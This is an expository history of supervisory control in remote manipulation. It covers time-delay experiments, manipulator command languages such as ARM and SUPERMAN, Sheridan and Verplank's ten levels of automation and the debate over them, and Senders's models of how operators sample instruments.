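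At the long delay, the subroutines cut the average number of commands by about a third for both students, from 32.2 to 20.5 and from 24.2 to 16.4. Each average came from at least ten runs, and McCandlish found the differences statistically significant. The early carelessness also seems to have worn off. When McCandlish removed only the lifting subroutine, D.B. needed 6.6 more commands in total, nearly all of them for grasping and lifting the block.

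The time did not fall in the same way. The subroutines appear to have saved D.B. 53 seconds, but practice explains almost all of that gain, since he took only 210 seconds when he went back to controlling the jaws by hand. K.C. took 56 seconds longer with the subroutines, even though he had more practice by then. Without a delay, the subroutines added 42% to K.C.'s time and 54% to D.B.'s, which irritated them both.

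The move-and-wait formula helps to explain this. The time added by the delay, divided by the 13 seconds that each wait lasted, gives a rough count of the waits. D.B. waited about nine times by hand and five times with the subroutines. That saved him about 52 seconds, but the movements themselves took 49 seconds longer with the subroutines. K.C. waited eleven times by hand and twelve with the subroutines, so he had no saving to offset the slower movements. Fewer commands do not guarantee fewer waits, because an operator can send several commands before stopping to look, or send one and then wait to see whether it worked. McCandlish observed that his operators went on waiting for confirmation.

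Both students still said that the subroutines were very useful at the long delay. They seemed less strained with them, and D.B. objected when he had to work without them. McCandlish concluded that supervision had reduced the mental effort more than the time. That is plausible, but he did not measure effort directly and relied only on their comments and his own impressions.

The experiment, with two students and one block, shows that supervision can reduce commands without saving time, but not how often this would happen. One student seems to have cut his waiting and the other did not, so the results give no reliable estimate for operators in general. The subroutines tested were slow, and a faster set might have saved D.B. a good deal of time. The delays tested were also far shorter than the 188 seconds for Mars, where avoiding four waits would save more than twelve minutes and a slow subroutine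 would hardly matter.

Whitney read more into the results than they support. He wrote that the subroutines made the task so easy that the operators relaxed and made more errors than by hand. At the long delay, D.B. failed 5 times while completing 10 runs with the subroutines. By hand, he failed 4 times in one set of 10 completed runs and 10 times in the other. K.C. failed 6 times with the subroutines and 6 times by hand. McCandlish himself suspected some carelessness, but his test found no significant difference in errors.

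The most telling result may have been how operators used the display. The computer turned it off while a subroutine was running, but operators could call it up. Ferrell and Sheridan reported that operators frequently did so when a subroutine had bugs and might not work, to reassure themselves that the system was still going. Later researchers studied this kind of checking as a question of trust in automation. Ferrell and Sheridan's remedy was to build in enough error traps and diagnostics to justify the operator's confidence.

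McCandlish suggested sending occasional still pictures while a subroutine ran. He had reason to think stills would be enough, because in separate runs under manual control, subjects D.B. and K.C. took about as long with a still picture shown for 0.6 seconds every 4.2 seconds as with equally brief moving views. A less experienced subject took 176 seconds with the stills and 140 with the moving views, but he did all the runs with stills first, so practice may explain the difference.

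## Giving instructions to a manipulator: command languages and their tests

McCandlish's students could start and stop his three subroutines, but they could not write a fourth. If the job had included turning a valve, they would have had to do that part by hand. Teaching, the supervisor's second step, requires a way to give the computer instructions that its programmer did not foresee. From the late 1960s, engineers at MIT and elsewhere built languages for this, and some timed operators using them.

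### Showing and telling

An analogic command resembles the movement the operator wants. She pushes a joystick left, or moves a master arm, and the remote arm moves the same way. A symbolic command, such as typing a word or pressing a labelled button, gets its meaning from a code.

Suppose an operator wants the arm to grip a valve handle and turn it until it stops. She can show where the handle is by moving the master arm until the remote jaws surround it. To give the same position in symbols, she would need the angle of every joint of the arm, which she is unlikely to know. The instruction "until it stops" is easy to state in symbols but hard to show, because the handle might stop after one turn or after six. According to Brooks and Sheridan, William Verplank, who wrote his MIT master's thesis on the subject in the 1960s, suggested that the best computer-controlled manipulator would accept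 both kinds of command.

The earliest languages used symbols. Ernst had one for his block-stacking hand, and in 1967 Barber, a student at MIT, produced another, called MANTRAN. In such a language, a program to find a block might begin by moving the hand left until a touch sensor fires or the hand has travelled 30 centimetres. If the sensor has fired, the computer goes on to the grasping steps; otherwise it moves the hand five centimetres forward and sweeps again. With a transmission delay, the operator would wait once for the whole search instead of once for each sweep, but she would still have to type in where the search should start.

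### The ARM language

The Stanford Research Institute built a system that accepted both kinds of command. *Tactile Perception Studies Related to Teleoperator Systems* (Hill and Bliss, 1971) described three levels of control. At the lowest, the operator wore a brace that measured the angles of her arm, and a mechanical arm with seven joints copied them. She could also set each joint with a knob.

At the second level, she typed two characters, one for a test and one for an action. The pair "T,O" opened the jaws if the thumb sensor was touching something. The system had six tests and 17 actions, which made 102 possible instructions. At the third level, she loaded a whole program of these instructions into the remote computer and started it with a single command. A small computer simulated both the local and the remote machine and delayed all communication between them.

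Hill and Bliss, in *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*, explained how their programming language, ARM, differed from Ernst's and from MANTRAN. In ARM, the operator could move the brace and tell the computer to use "this" position. Their main example was a 116-instruction program for unscrewing a nut. The operator moved the arm to where the nut should end up and stored that position, then did the same for a point an inch or two behind the nut. She then gripped the nut and started the program.

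After each half-turn, the computer pulled the hand gently towards the point behind the nut. If the hand got there, the nut was off, and the arm carried it to the final position and dropped it. If not, the arm went back for another half-turn.

They tested the program, modified to make full turns, against direct control with the knobs. One operator unscrewed a nut from a 16-millimetre bolt and dropped it into a small container about 40 centimetres away. He did this twice under each condition, with no delay and with a delay of 2.6 seconds. The program was faster in both cases, and with the delay it cut the total time by a factor of more than five.

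The test favoured the program in two ways. First, the operator used knobs to set seven joints one at a time, which is slow. He did so because he could not hold the brace still for several minutes and because a human wrist cannot make a full turn. Second, the times included showing the computer the positions but not writing the 116 instructions. The factor of five is only a rough guide because the test had one operator, whose initials match Hill's. It is easier to believe that the program was faster, since under manual control he had to find his grip on the nut again after every turn, and each attempt could involve several waits.

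The system also let the operator feel contact through 21 jets of air aimed at her hand. The jets did not move the control, so they avoided the instability of delayed force feedback.

### SUPERMAN

Thurston Brooks built SUPERMAN at MIT under Sheridan's supervision, using one of Argonne's master-slave arms. The operator entered commands on a box of buttons with a dial for quantities such as force. Each button clicked and beeped, and the command appeared on a screen. She could test a new program by running it one line at a time.

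The table gives Brooks's program for removing a nut.

| Line | Command | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | RELATIVE | The computer measures all positions from where the hand is at the start |
| 2 | LABEL 1 | Marks a place to return to |
| 3 | DPATH | The hand goes to a position the operator has shown, on the nut |
| 4 | GRASP | The jaws close with a set force |
| 5 | DPATH | The hand goes to a second shown position, turned by 180 degrees |
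| 6 | INCREMENT | The hand pulls back a set distance |
| 7 | IF FORCE | If the pull meets more than 100 units of force, line 8 comes next; otherwise line 9 does |
| 8 | GO TO 2 | The nut is still on |
| 9 | GO TO 3 | The nut is free |
| 10 | LABEL 2 | Marks the steps for a nut that is still on |
| 11 | INCREMENT | The hand moves forward again |
| 12 | OPEN | The jaws let go |
| 13 | GO TO 1 | The hand turns back and takes a new grip |
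| 14 | LABEL 3 | The program ends with the nut in the jaws |

This takes about two dozen button presses, four settings of the dial and two movements of the master arm. The two positions are analogic and nearly everything else is symbolic. If the jaws slipped off the nut, the pull would also meet little force, so the force test would pass and the program would end as though it had succeeded.

The first line lets one program work on any nut. The operator places the manipulator's hand on the nut and presses a button, and the computer shifts the recorded positions to match. Brooks called such tasks relative. For absolute tasks, such as fetching a tool from a rack fixed to the vehicle, the position is already stored in the computer, so the operator only has to press the button.

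Both kinds assume that the work stays still once the program has started, which may not be true of a submersible in a current. Doelling (1981), in *Progress in Underwater Telemanipulator Research*, reported that MIT researchers mounted the work on a moving table and added a system that compensated for its motion. The compensation substantially shortened most tasks but made no noticeable difference to turning a valve.

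### What the SUPERMAN tests found

Brooks and Sheridan chose six tasks that resembled underwater work, and compared control through the computer with four kinds of manual control. Two used the master arm, one with force feedback and one without. In the other two, the operator set the speed of the remote arm with a joystick or with switches. The subjects watched on television, with either one camera view or two.

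One subject, Brooks, had more than 200 hours of practice. Four others trained for about 20 hours on average, and two had only three hours. One of the trained subjects was faster than Brooks after five minutes of practice and made fewer errors. Three subjects did each of the first four tasks, but only one did the last two.

| Task | Manual controls that were faster than the computer |
| --- | --- |
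| Fetching a tool | Master arm with force feedback |
| Returning a tool | Master arm with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | Master arm with force feedback |
| Sorting 13 blocks into two buckets | Master arm, with or without force feedback |
| Opening or closing a valve | None with one camera view; the simpler controls with two |
| Digging with a shovel | Master arm, with or without force feedback |

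The computer was faster than the joystick and the switches in every task. Its advantage was largest on the two tool tasks, where the operator did not have to position the hand first. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan attribute the master arm's speed to the fact that the computer spent time on calculations and followed rigid paths, while people blended their movements and adapted them as they went. The results supported Goertz's belief in force feedback.

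Supervision reduced errors in nearly every comparison, though the difference from the master arm with force feedback was sometimes too small to be meaningful. It also introduced a new kind of error. In the sorting task, subjects occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the arm moved correctly but delivered the block to the wrong bucket.

The untrained subjects gained more from the computer than the trained ones. That makes sense, because the computer does its part equally well for everyone, and a novice would do that part worse than a trained operator.

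For the nut and the valve, Brooks calculated the supervised times by measuring how long a subject took to position the hand under manual control and adding the computer's fixed running time. This saved several hundred runs and is probably accurate enough, but it leaves out any hesitation in handing control to the computer.

He had also planned to test a transmission delay and a slow picture rate, but could not get them working in time. He and Sheridan argued that such conditions could only make manual control worse and supervision look better. The Stanford result supports them on delay. But their argument needs a qualification for relative tasks, because an operator who must place the hand on the nut before starting the program also has to move and wait.

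Poor pictures alone may do less harm than expected. Doelling described later MIT experiments in which subjects used a master arm while watching through a link that carried only 10,000 or 20,000 bits per second, compared with about 47 million for ordinary television. At the higher rate, one picture at the sharpest setting would have taken about two and a half seconds to arrive, so the subjects had to choose between sharper pictures and more frequent ones. They could still put pegs in holes and remove nuts. Doelling cautioned that the experiments were limited.

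### When teaching pays

SUPERMAN's times, like Stanford's, did not include the time spent writing the program. Suppose that writing one takes ten minutes and saves 30 seconds per nut. The operator then recovers the writing time by the twentieth nut. If a delay raises the saving to five minutes per nut, she recovers it by the second. An operator with a good master arm and only one nut to remove should remove it under manual control.

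Sheridan and Verplank had proposed that direct control would be quicker for simple tasks, and supervision for tasks above some level of complexity. Brooks and Sheridan tried to find that level, using the time each task took under manual control as a measure of its complexity. But the nut and valve tasks swapped places in the ranking when the subject used switches instead of a joystick. A task's complexity should not depend on the control, so the measure must have reflected something else. Brooks and Sheridan concluded that their results neither confirmed nor refuted the proposal.

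*Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation* (Chu, Crooks and Freedy, 1980) covers four years of work at Perceptronics, a company near Los Angeles. Commands the operator had defined in advance significantly cut the time for a repetitive task, and the benefit grew with practice. Chains of commands helped when the task consisted of separate steps along simple paths, or when the operator could not see well. An automatic command that sent the arm to a stored position brought no immediate improvement. Chu, Crooks and Freedy also warned that computer help could be worse than manual control if communicating with the computer was awkward.

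A command language can be awkward if it is too much like ordinary speech. Brooks and Sheridan pointed out that a surgeon says "scalpel" rather than a full sentence, and that Perceptronics's sentence-like language took several keystrokes to record a position that SUPERMAN recorded with one. However, the operator has to learn the shorter code.

Another way to save the operator's time is to let her state only the goal, such as "open the valve", and leave the computer to work out the steps. Whitney's plotting table accepted such commands. This saves no time if the computer takes longer to plan than she would. Brooks and Sheridan expected command languages to move gradually towards stating goals as computers became faster at planning.

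### Drawing the arm ahead of its picture

Even with programs, the operator has to wait while bringing the hand to the nut. Predictor displays, which Sheridan's laboratory and others developed for manipulators in the 1980s, address this part of the job. Hill and Bliss had mentioned them in 1971 as a possible part of a control station. The displays use the local model from Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 design.

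The operator's own computer uses the geometry of the arm to calculate where her commands will put it, and draws the result as a stick figure over the delayed television picture. She steers the stick figure to the nut without waiting. The arm in the picture follows the same path after the delay. The nut has not moved, so the delayed picture still shows its correct position.

The move-and-wait formula gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. In the earlier example, a task with four waits took 13.2 seconds with the Moon's delay. If the stick figure removes every wait except a last one to check the result, the time falls by nearly two-thirds, to 4.8 seconds.

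The time saved in practice depends on how accurately the computer draws the arm. For a plate with three millimetres of clearance, like the tighter one in Black's experiment, a drawing that is off by five millimetres would make the operator go back to moving and waiting. The stick figure also does not make up for the difficulty of judging depth from a single television view.

The computer cannot predict whether the jaws will slip or the threads will cross unless it also has a good model of the nut. An operator with both tools would therefore use the stick figure to bring the hand to the nut, then a program with a force test, running at the remote site, to remove it.

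## How much to hand to the computer: the ten levels of automation

An operator who uses a program to remove a nut makes most of the decisions beforehand. She chooses the nut, the grip and the amount of force that indicates the nut is still on, and the computer carries out her choices. A designer could let the computer decide more, by having it suggest a grip, or choose one and start turning without asking. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) arranged these possibilities on a scale of ten levels of automation. Each level specifies whether the person or the computer proposes, decides on and carries out an action, and what the computer tells the person about it.

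### Why the group did not wait for robots

The scale came from a 188-page review of undersea work that covered vehicles, sensors, programming languages and operator performance. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's undersea research, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory that was developing its own supervised arm for a free-swimming submersible.

Around 1970 a diver could still do most jobs better than an unmanned vehicle with an arm. By the late 1970s the MIT group thought divers were losing this advantage. Commercial divers were dying in the North Sea at an alarming rate, and television cameras could work in less light than the human eye. People could go down in a submersible, which gave them a wide view and good depth perception at close range, but the pressure hull and life support made it far more expensive than the same vehicle without a crew.

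That left the question of how much the unmanned vehicle should do by itself. Factory-style automation suited only tasks that were the same every time, and many undersea tasks were not. Fully independent robots had some appeal, but nobody had one that could do such work or knew how to build one. Failures were also very costly under the sea, as they were in space, so the group favoured conservative designs. They advised adding modest computer help to remotely operated machines and leaving the sensing, remembering and deciding to a person, at least for higher-level planning.

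They expected computers to take over some of these functions in time, making the person's remaining functions more demanding and good communication between person and computer more necessary. Their argument about the lack of robots depended on the technology of the 1970s, but their argument about cost has lasted better because a broken vehicle on the seabed is still hard to recover.

### Trading and sharing control

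The group contrasted shared control, in which the person and the computer work on a task together, with traded control, in which one does the task and then hands it to the other.

SUPERMAN's nut program is an example of trading control, since the operator hands over the whole job and takes it back when the nut is off or something goes wrong. She would be sharing control if she moved the arm while the computer kept the grip force steady. Sharing can make her work easier or extend what she can do, for instance by letting her move more finely than her hand could alone. In trading, the computer can back her up in case she fails or replace her altogether.

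Trading control creates a problem at the handover. While SUPERMAN ran a program, the remote arm moved and the master arm did not follow it, so the two were in different positions when the operator wanted control back. Brooks had to add a separate takeover state to handle the mismatch. Sharing avoids this problem because the operator never gives up control, but that also means she cannot do something else in the meantime.

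Engineers now have the same argument about cars. A car can share control by pushing gently on the steering wheel while the driver holds it, or trade control by steering alone until it hands control back to the driver. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, took opposite sides and eventually agreed that trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones.

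### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's scale applies to a single decision. The table paraphrases it.

| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Carries out a decision that the person has made alone |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
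| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time for her to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if she asks |
| 9 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if the program judges that she should know |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person |

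Suppose an arm on a submersible is opening a valve, and the valve sticks. The arm could push harder, rock the handle, or leave the valve alone.

At level 1, the operator thinks of these options and chooses to rock the handle without the computer's help, then tells the computer to do it.

At level 5, the computer proposes rocking the handle and waits for the operator's approval before moving the arm. If she is busy with another vehicle, the valve stays stuck until she answers.

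At level 6, the computer announces that it will rock the handle in ten seconds. If the operator is too busy to respond, the arm moves, whereas at level 5 it would have waited for her approval. She may have less than ten seconds to veto the action. If the submersible has no cable and sends its messages by sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, a message from three kilometres away takes two seconds to reach her and her veto takes two seconds to get back. That leaves her six seconds to notice the message, think about it and press the button.

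At level 10, the computer decides whether the valve needs any action, which action to take and whether to tell the operator. If the computer breaks the handle, she may not find out until the next vehicle visits.

The numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens to the valve when the operator is away, while moving from level 7 to level 8 changes only what the computer tells her afterwards. The same system can also work at different levels for different decisions, so it might choose its own grip at level 7 and ask permission to push harder at level 5.

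### Separate levels for seeing, analysing, deciding and acting

A computer can also help before there is anything to decide, for example by aiming the cameras or working out from a record of forces that the valve has corroded. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens were psychologists who studied attention and automation.

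A designer can set a different level for each of the four stages. The submersible could have cameras that aim themselves, a program that diagnoses corrosion, no advice about what to do next, and an arm that carries out whatever the operator chooses. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels fit the deciding stage best, since they describe options, approval and vetoes. For the other stages, the levels run from manual to automatic.

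The 2000 article also reworded the scale, and later writers often quote the new wording. At level 1 the computer now gives no help, even with carrying out the decision. At level 3 it narrows the options to a few, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A designer would choose a type and level of automation, then consider its effects on the operator, such as changes in her workload, skills and awareness of what the system is doing. She might also become complacent and check the automation less than its reliability warrants. The designer would then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do. How well this procedure works depends on how good the evidence is about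 each level's effects on people.

### What the experiments found

Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested their own ten-level scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both did the monitoring, generated options, selected one and carried it out. Thirty people performed a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed.

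While the system worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had left the actions to the computer recovered less well. Having the computer choose the option reduced workload and improved people's awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly.

When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. This result doesn't fit easily with any scale of levels, because if shared work lies between manual and automatic work, one would expect its results to lie between them too.

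Kaber and Endsley, with Emrah Onal, then tested several levels of automation on a simulated remote robot in an experiment published in 2000. More automation generally improved routine performance somewhat and lowered reported workload, but it left operators less aware of the situation, and they performed worse when they had to take over after a failure.

In 2014 Wickens and three other researchers combined 18 experiments, including both of these, in a meta-analysis. They ranked the systems within each experiment from less to more automated and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, between the degree of automation and each result. A τ of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase. They treated two systems as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant, so if two automated systems both beat manual control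 but did not differ significantly from each other, τ is 0.82.

| Result | Experiments | Average τ | τ for the remote robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | +0.32 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | −0.41 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | −0.78 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 | −0.63 |

The averages support the expectation that more automation helps while it works and hurts when it breaks down. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. The analysts concluded that there was no middle level below which automation brought benefits without costs.

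They also picked out six experiments that compared automation that only supplies or analyses information with automation that helps to choose the action. The average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They inferred that the most dangerous step is to stop people choosing actions for themselves. This fits the four-stage model well, but the figures in their table imply that only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The −0.90 is therefore weak evidence for a design rule, though it is a good reason to run more experiments.

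In the meta-analysis, the 1999 experiment was one of two in which workload rose strongly with automation, but Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer selected the options. Apparently, ranking whole systems from less to more automated can hide the effect of automating one function.

These correlations also don't show the size of the effects, which a designer needs to know. A τ of −0.34 would be the same whether a failure added two minutes or two hours. Suppose a higher level saves 20 seconds on each valve but adds 30 minutes when it fails. It saves time overall only if it fails less than about once in 90 valves.

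### The dispute over levels

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments with students, who were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Only three used experts. The analysts found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to settle that. One of the three, with professional air traffic controllers, found no effect of the degree of automation on any of the six measures in the analysis.

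Kaber himself later questioned whether levels could predict how people behave or help designers much. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear power plant operation, agreed with much of his criticism. They found the gap between prediction and observation frustrating, and wrote that models based on how people process information may not describe operators in complex systems. They wanted researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems facing designers of real systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach, arguing that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

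Another objection, which better experiments would not answer, is that a scale of levels leaves out how the person and the computer depend on each other. Two submersibles might both handle the stuck valve at level 6. One only announces that it will rock the handle, while the other also shows the force on the handle and lets the operator reply "rock it more gently". Both are at the same level, although the operator of the second can see trouble coming and correct it without stopping the arm. She depends on the computer's force readings, and the computer may depend on her to recognize that the handle is bending.

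Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a related criticism in 2002. They objected to dividing work by what people and machines each do better, since automation changes the work left to people, and argued that designers should ask how people and machines can work together. Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted that automation changes people's work. The two groups disagreed over whether choosing a level for each function helps a designer foresee the change.

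In *Automation*, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan wrote that no single model covers supervisory control. Many models apply to its functions, from planning to learning, and he thought it was still difficult to work out the proper human role in each context. This does not rebut the critics' point about dependence, but it implies that the scale was never meant to fully describe how a person and a computer work together, and that designers who use it that way expect too much of it.

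Advocates of human-centred AI also object that a single scale from manual to automatic implies that more automation must mean less human control. The predictor display is a counterexample. It automates a calculation that the operator could hardly do in her head, and it gives her better control of the arm. The four-stage model can accommodate the display, which automates analysis and leaves the decisions to her. The model handles shared control less well, where the operator and the computer act at the same time.

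Researchers were still using the idea of levels in 2025. Some who worked on human-centred factories cited the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure as a reason for adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes with the circumstances, the operator's condition or her performance. This might keep her involved when she has time to spare and help her when she does not, but she has to know which level is in force. If the system moves from level 5 to level 6 without her noticing, she may think the arm is waiting for her approval when it is about to move.

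## How a supervisor divides attention among many instruments

An operator can notice a change in what the automation is doing only if she looks at the display that shows it. She has to stay alert when nothing is happening and choose where to look when there are more displays than she can watch.

Psychologists studied alertness first. *Workload Transition*, a report from the US National Research Council, describes wartime radar observers who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for the blips of German submarines. Although well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test of 1948, a pointer moved round a dial in equal steps, and the observer had to report an occasional double step. As the watch went on, observers detected fewer double steps and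 took longer to respond. Shorter watches, breaks and feedback on their performance helped, and amphetamines helped for a short time.

The clock test had one display and one kind of signal, which disappeared immediately. A control room has many instruments whose readings change continuously, and a reading that drifts out of limits often stays there for a while. The operator can therefore recover from a moment's inattention, but she can also miss an abnormal reading while fully alert because she is looking at another dial.

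### Two looks per cycle

John Senders, of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, treated monitoring as a sampling problem. He developed the idea in the 1950s and published a fuller version in 1964.

If a pointer swings from side to side once every ten seconds (0.1 hertz), an operator who looks every ten seconds finds it in the same place each time and may think it is still. If she looks every five seconds, she can catch it on both sides. A real pointer combines many swings, slow and fast, and its bandwidth *W* is the frequency of the fastest. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had pointed out that 2*W* readings a second are enough to reconstruct the whole movement. Senders's ideal observer therefore looks at each dial 2*W* times a second.

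If each look lasts *D* seconds, the dial takes up a fraction 2*WD* of her time. The table gives the result for three dials, and then for a fourth, with looks of 0.6 seconds.

| Bandwidth of dial (hertz) | Looks per second | Share of operator's time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 24% |
| Total for three dials | 0.7 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 60% |
| Total for four dials | 1.7 | 102% |

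The operator has more than half her time free with three dials but cannot keep up with the fourth. Senders wanted designers to be able to calculate this before they added an instrument to a panel.

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, also worked out how long a look should last:

*D* = *K* log₂(*A*/*E*) + *C*

*A* is the typical size of the pointer's movements, *E* is the error the operator can tolerate, *K* is the time she needs to take in one bit of information, and *C* is a fixed time that includes moving her eyes. The formula draws on experiments in which people responded more slowly when there were more possible signals. Merkel, for example, measured reaction times of 187 milliseconds with one possible signal and 622 milliseconds with ten.

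Suppose *C* is 0.3 seconds and *K* is 0.1 seconds. Reading a dial to one part in eight takes three bits, so each look lasts 0.6 seconds. Reading it to one part in sixteen takes four bits, so each look lasts 0.7 seconds, and the three dials then occupy 49% of the operator's time instead of 42%. A designer can therefore overload the operator by demanding more precision as well as by adding dials.

All of this assumes that the supervisor attends to one thing at a time. The psychologist Donald Hebb thought researchers had exaggerated this limit, since people seem to argue while driving. Senders and colleagues replied that observers often mistake rapid switching for doing two things at once. The assumption is safer for reading dials than for attention in general, because the eyes can point in only one direction at a time. Even so, a person may notice a large movement out of the corner of her eye.

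Even at 42%, two dials can need reading at the same moment. One then has to wait, and whatever it shows while it waits may go unseen. A total below 100% is therefore necessary but does not guarantee that the operator will see everything in time. Senders and his co-workers proposed treating the dials as a queue and calculating how often a dial would have to wait.

### Six dials and five students

Researchers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base recorded pilots' eye movements between 1949 and 1954. They took frequent looks as a sign that an instrument was important, and long looks as a sign that it was hard to read. Their records did not show how the instruments had moved, so Senders could not use them to test his theory and had to run his own experiments.

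For the 1966 report, five high-school students each watched six dials, arranged in two rows of three, while a film camera recorded their eyes. The pointers moved at random, with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 hertz. The students pressed a silent switch whenever a pointer passed 40 on a scale from −50 to 50. From earlier studies, Senders estimated that a look took 0.4 seconds on average, including the eye movement, so a student could make 2.5 looks a second. The six bandwidths add up to 1.2 hertz and so require 2.4 looks a second, or 96% of a student's time.

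Senders and colleagues concluded that the results overall strongly supported the simple theory of how often and how long people look. But the 2*W* rule was derived for a person who has to reconstruct a pointer's whole movement and so needs to see every swing. The students had to report only extreme values, so they could ignore small movements near the centre.

The researchers acknowledged this. They explained that the rule had fitted their earlier experiment because all the signals were equally strong and had the same limits, so the number of looks had to be proportional to bandwidth. If one dial's limit had been much closer to its centre than the others', people would have looked at it more often than its bandwidth implied. The experiments are good evidence that people look more often at faster dials, but weaker evidence that they look exactly 2*W* times a second.

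The theory also had to allow for consecutive looks at the same dial, which appeared on film as one long look. Suppose an observer picks each dial at random, in proportion to how often it needs reading. If the fastest dial gets 40% of her looks, then 40% of the time her next look lands on it again, and she would appear to look at it 0.58 times a second instead of 0.96. The slowest dial would lose only 2.5% of its looks in this way.

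The same calculation predicts how her eyes should move between dials. About 29% of the visible movements should be between the two fastest dials. In laboratory tests, predictions of this kind accounted for nearly all the movements that Senders recorded. They fit less closely in an aircraft, where a pilot who sees one instrument go wrong looks at a related one.

Senders, Carbonell and Ward reported in *Human Visual Sampling Processes* (1969) that real observers also looked at slow dials more often than any simple theory predicted. They suggested that the reason was a limit of vision. An observer who can see a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many looks, but she cannot see a very slow pointer move. Forgetting may also have contributed. The 1966 theory allowed an observer's uncertainty to grow as she forgot a reading, even if the pointer had hardly moved.

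Even with practice, people were slow to settle into a consistent way of looking at the instruments. In earlier experiments, their performance had not leveled off after 30 hours of watching four unrelated signals, an hour a day.

### How the last reading sets the next look

A person watching for extreme values should look again soon if a pointer was near its limit, and can wait if it was near the centre. Jerome Elkind, who co-wrote the 1966 report, worked out how long she can wait.

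Suppose the pointer was at *Y* when she last looked, measured from the centre. Its position after τ seconds is partly related to *Y*, with a correlation ρ that starts at 1 and falls as time passes. The best guess of its new position is ρ*Y*. The uncertainty around that guess is σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the pointer's usual spread. She should look again when the limit *L* is only *n* times that uncertainty away from the best guess:

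*L* = ρ*Y* + *n*σ√(1 − ρ²)

*n* depends on the risk she will accept. If she accepts a 1% chance that the pointer has passed the limit, *n* is 2.33. Suppose the limit is 2σ above the centre and the correlation decays as *e*^(−τ/10).

| Last reading | Time until the next look |
| --- | --- |
| At the centre | 6.7 seconds |
| Halfway to the limit | 1.3 seconds |
| Three-quarters of the way | 0.3 seconds |

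The last interval is shorter than a typical look, so in practice she would keep watching the pointer and check the other dials later. The formula helps explain why people check instruments at irregular intervals, which the 2*W* rule does not. The 1966 report offered several versions of this idea and called them untested.

### The cost of not looking

In a cockpit, a dial's limits depend on what the pilot is doing, and failing to notice that one dial has passed its limit can matter far more than missing another. A fuel gauge moves slowly, but an unexpected change could be disastrous. Roll changes quickly, but in some conditions a deviation does little harm. Altitude matters far more during a landing than in level flight.

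*A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling* (Carbonell, 1966) treats a pilot's instruments as a queue for attention. The urgency of each depends on how likely its reading is to have passed its limit and how serious that would be. In the model, the pilot looks at the instrument with the greatest combined risk at each moment.

Suppose a pilot who is landing thinks there is a 10% chance that roll has passed its limit, a 4% chance that altitude has, and a 0.05% chance that fuel has. She rates how serious these would be at 1, 20 and 100. Multiplying each chance by its rating gives risks of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.05, so she looks at the altimeter. In level flight at a safe height, the rating for altitude might be only 2. Its risk is then 0.08, so she looks at the roll indicator first.

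Jaime Carbonell, who also worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, dropped the laboratory assumption that a pointer returns to its centre by itself. An aircraft that drifts off its altitude stays off until the pilot corrects it. In his model, the best guess of a reading is the last value the pilot saw, and the uncertainty around it grows until the pilot looks again.

He tested the model with Senders and Jane Ward in a flight simulator altered to perform more like a modern fighter. Three pilots from the Massachusetts Air National Guard, each with more than 5,000 hours of flying, practised for five hours and then flew an instrument approach to Boston's Logan Airport. Electrodes on the skin around their eyes recorded where they were looking, while a computer stored the instrument readings and control movements ten times a second. The researchers then simulated the model and compared the share of looks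 each instrument received in the simulation with the share it received from the pilots.

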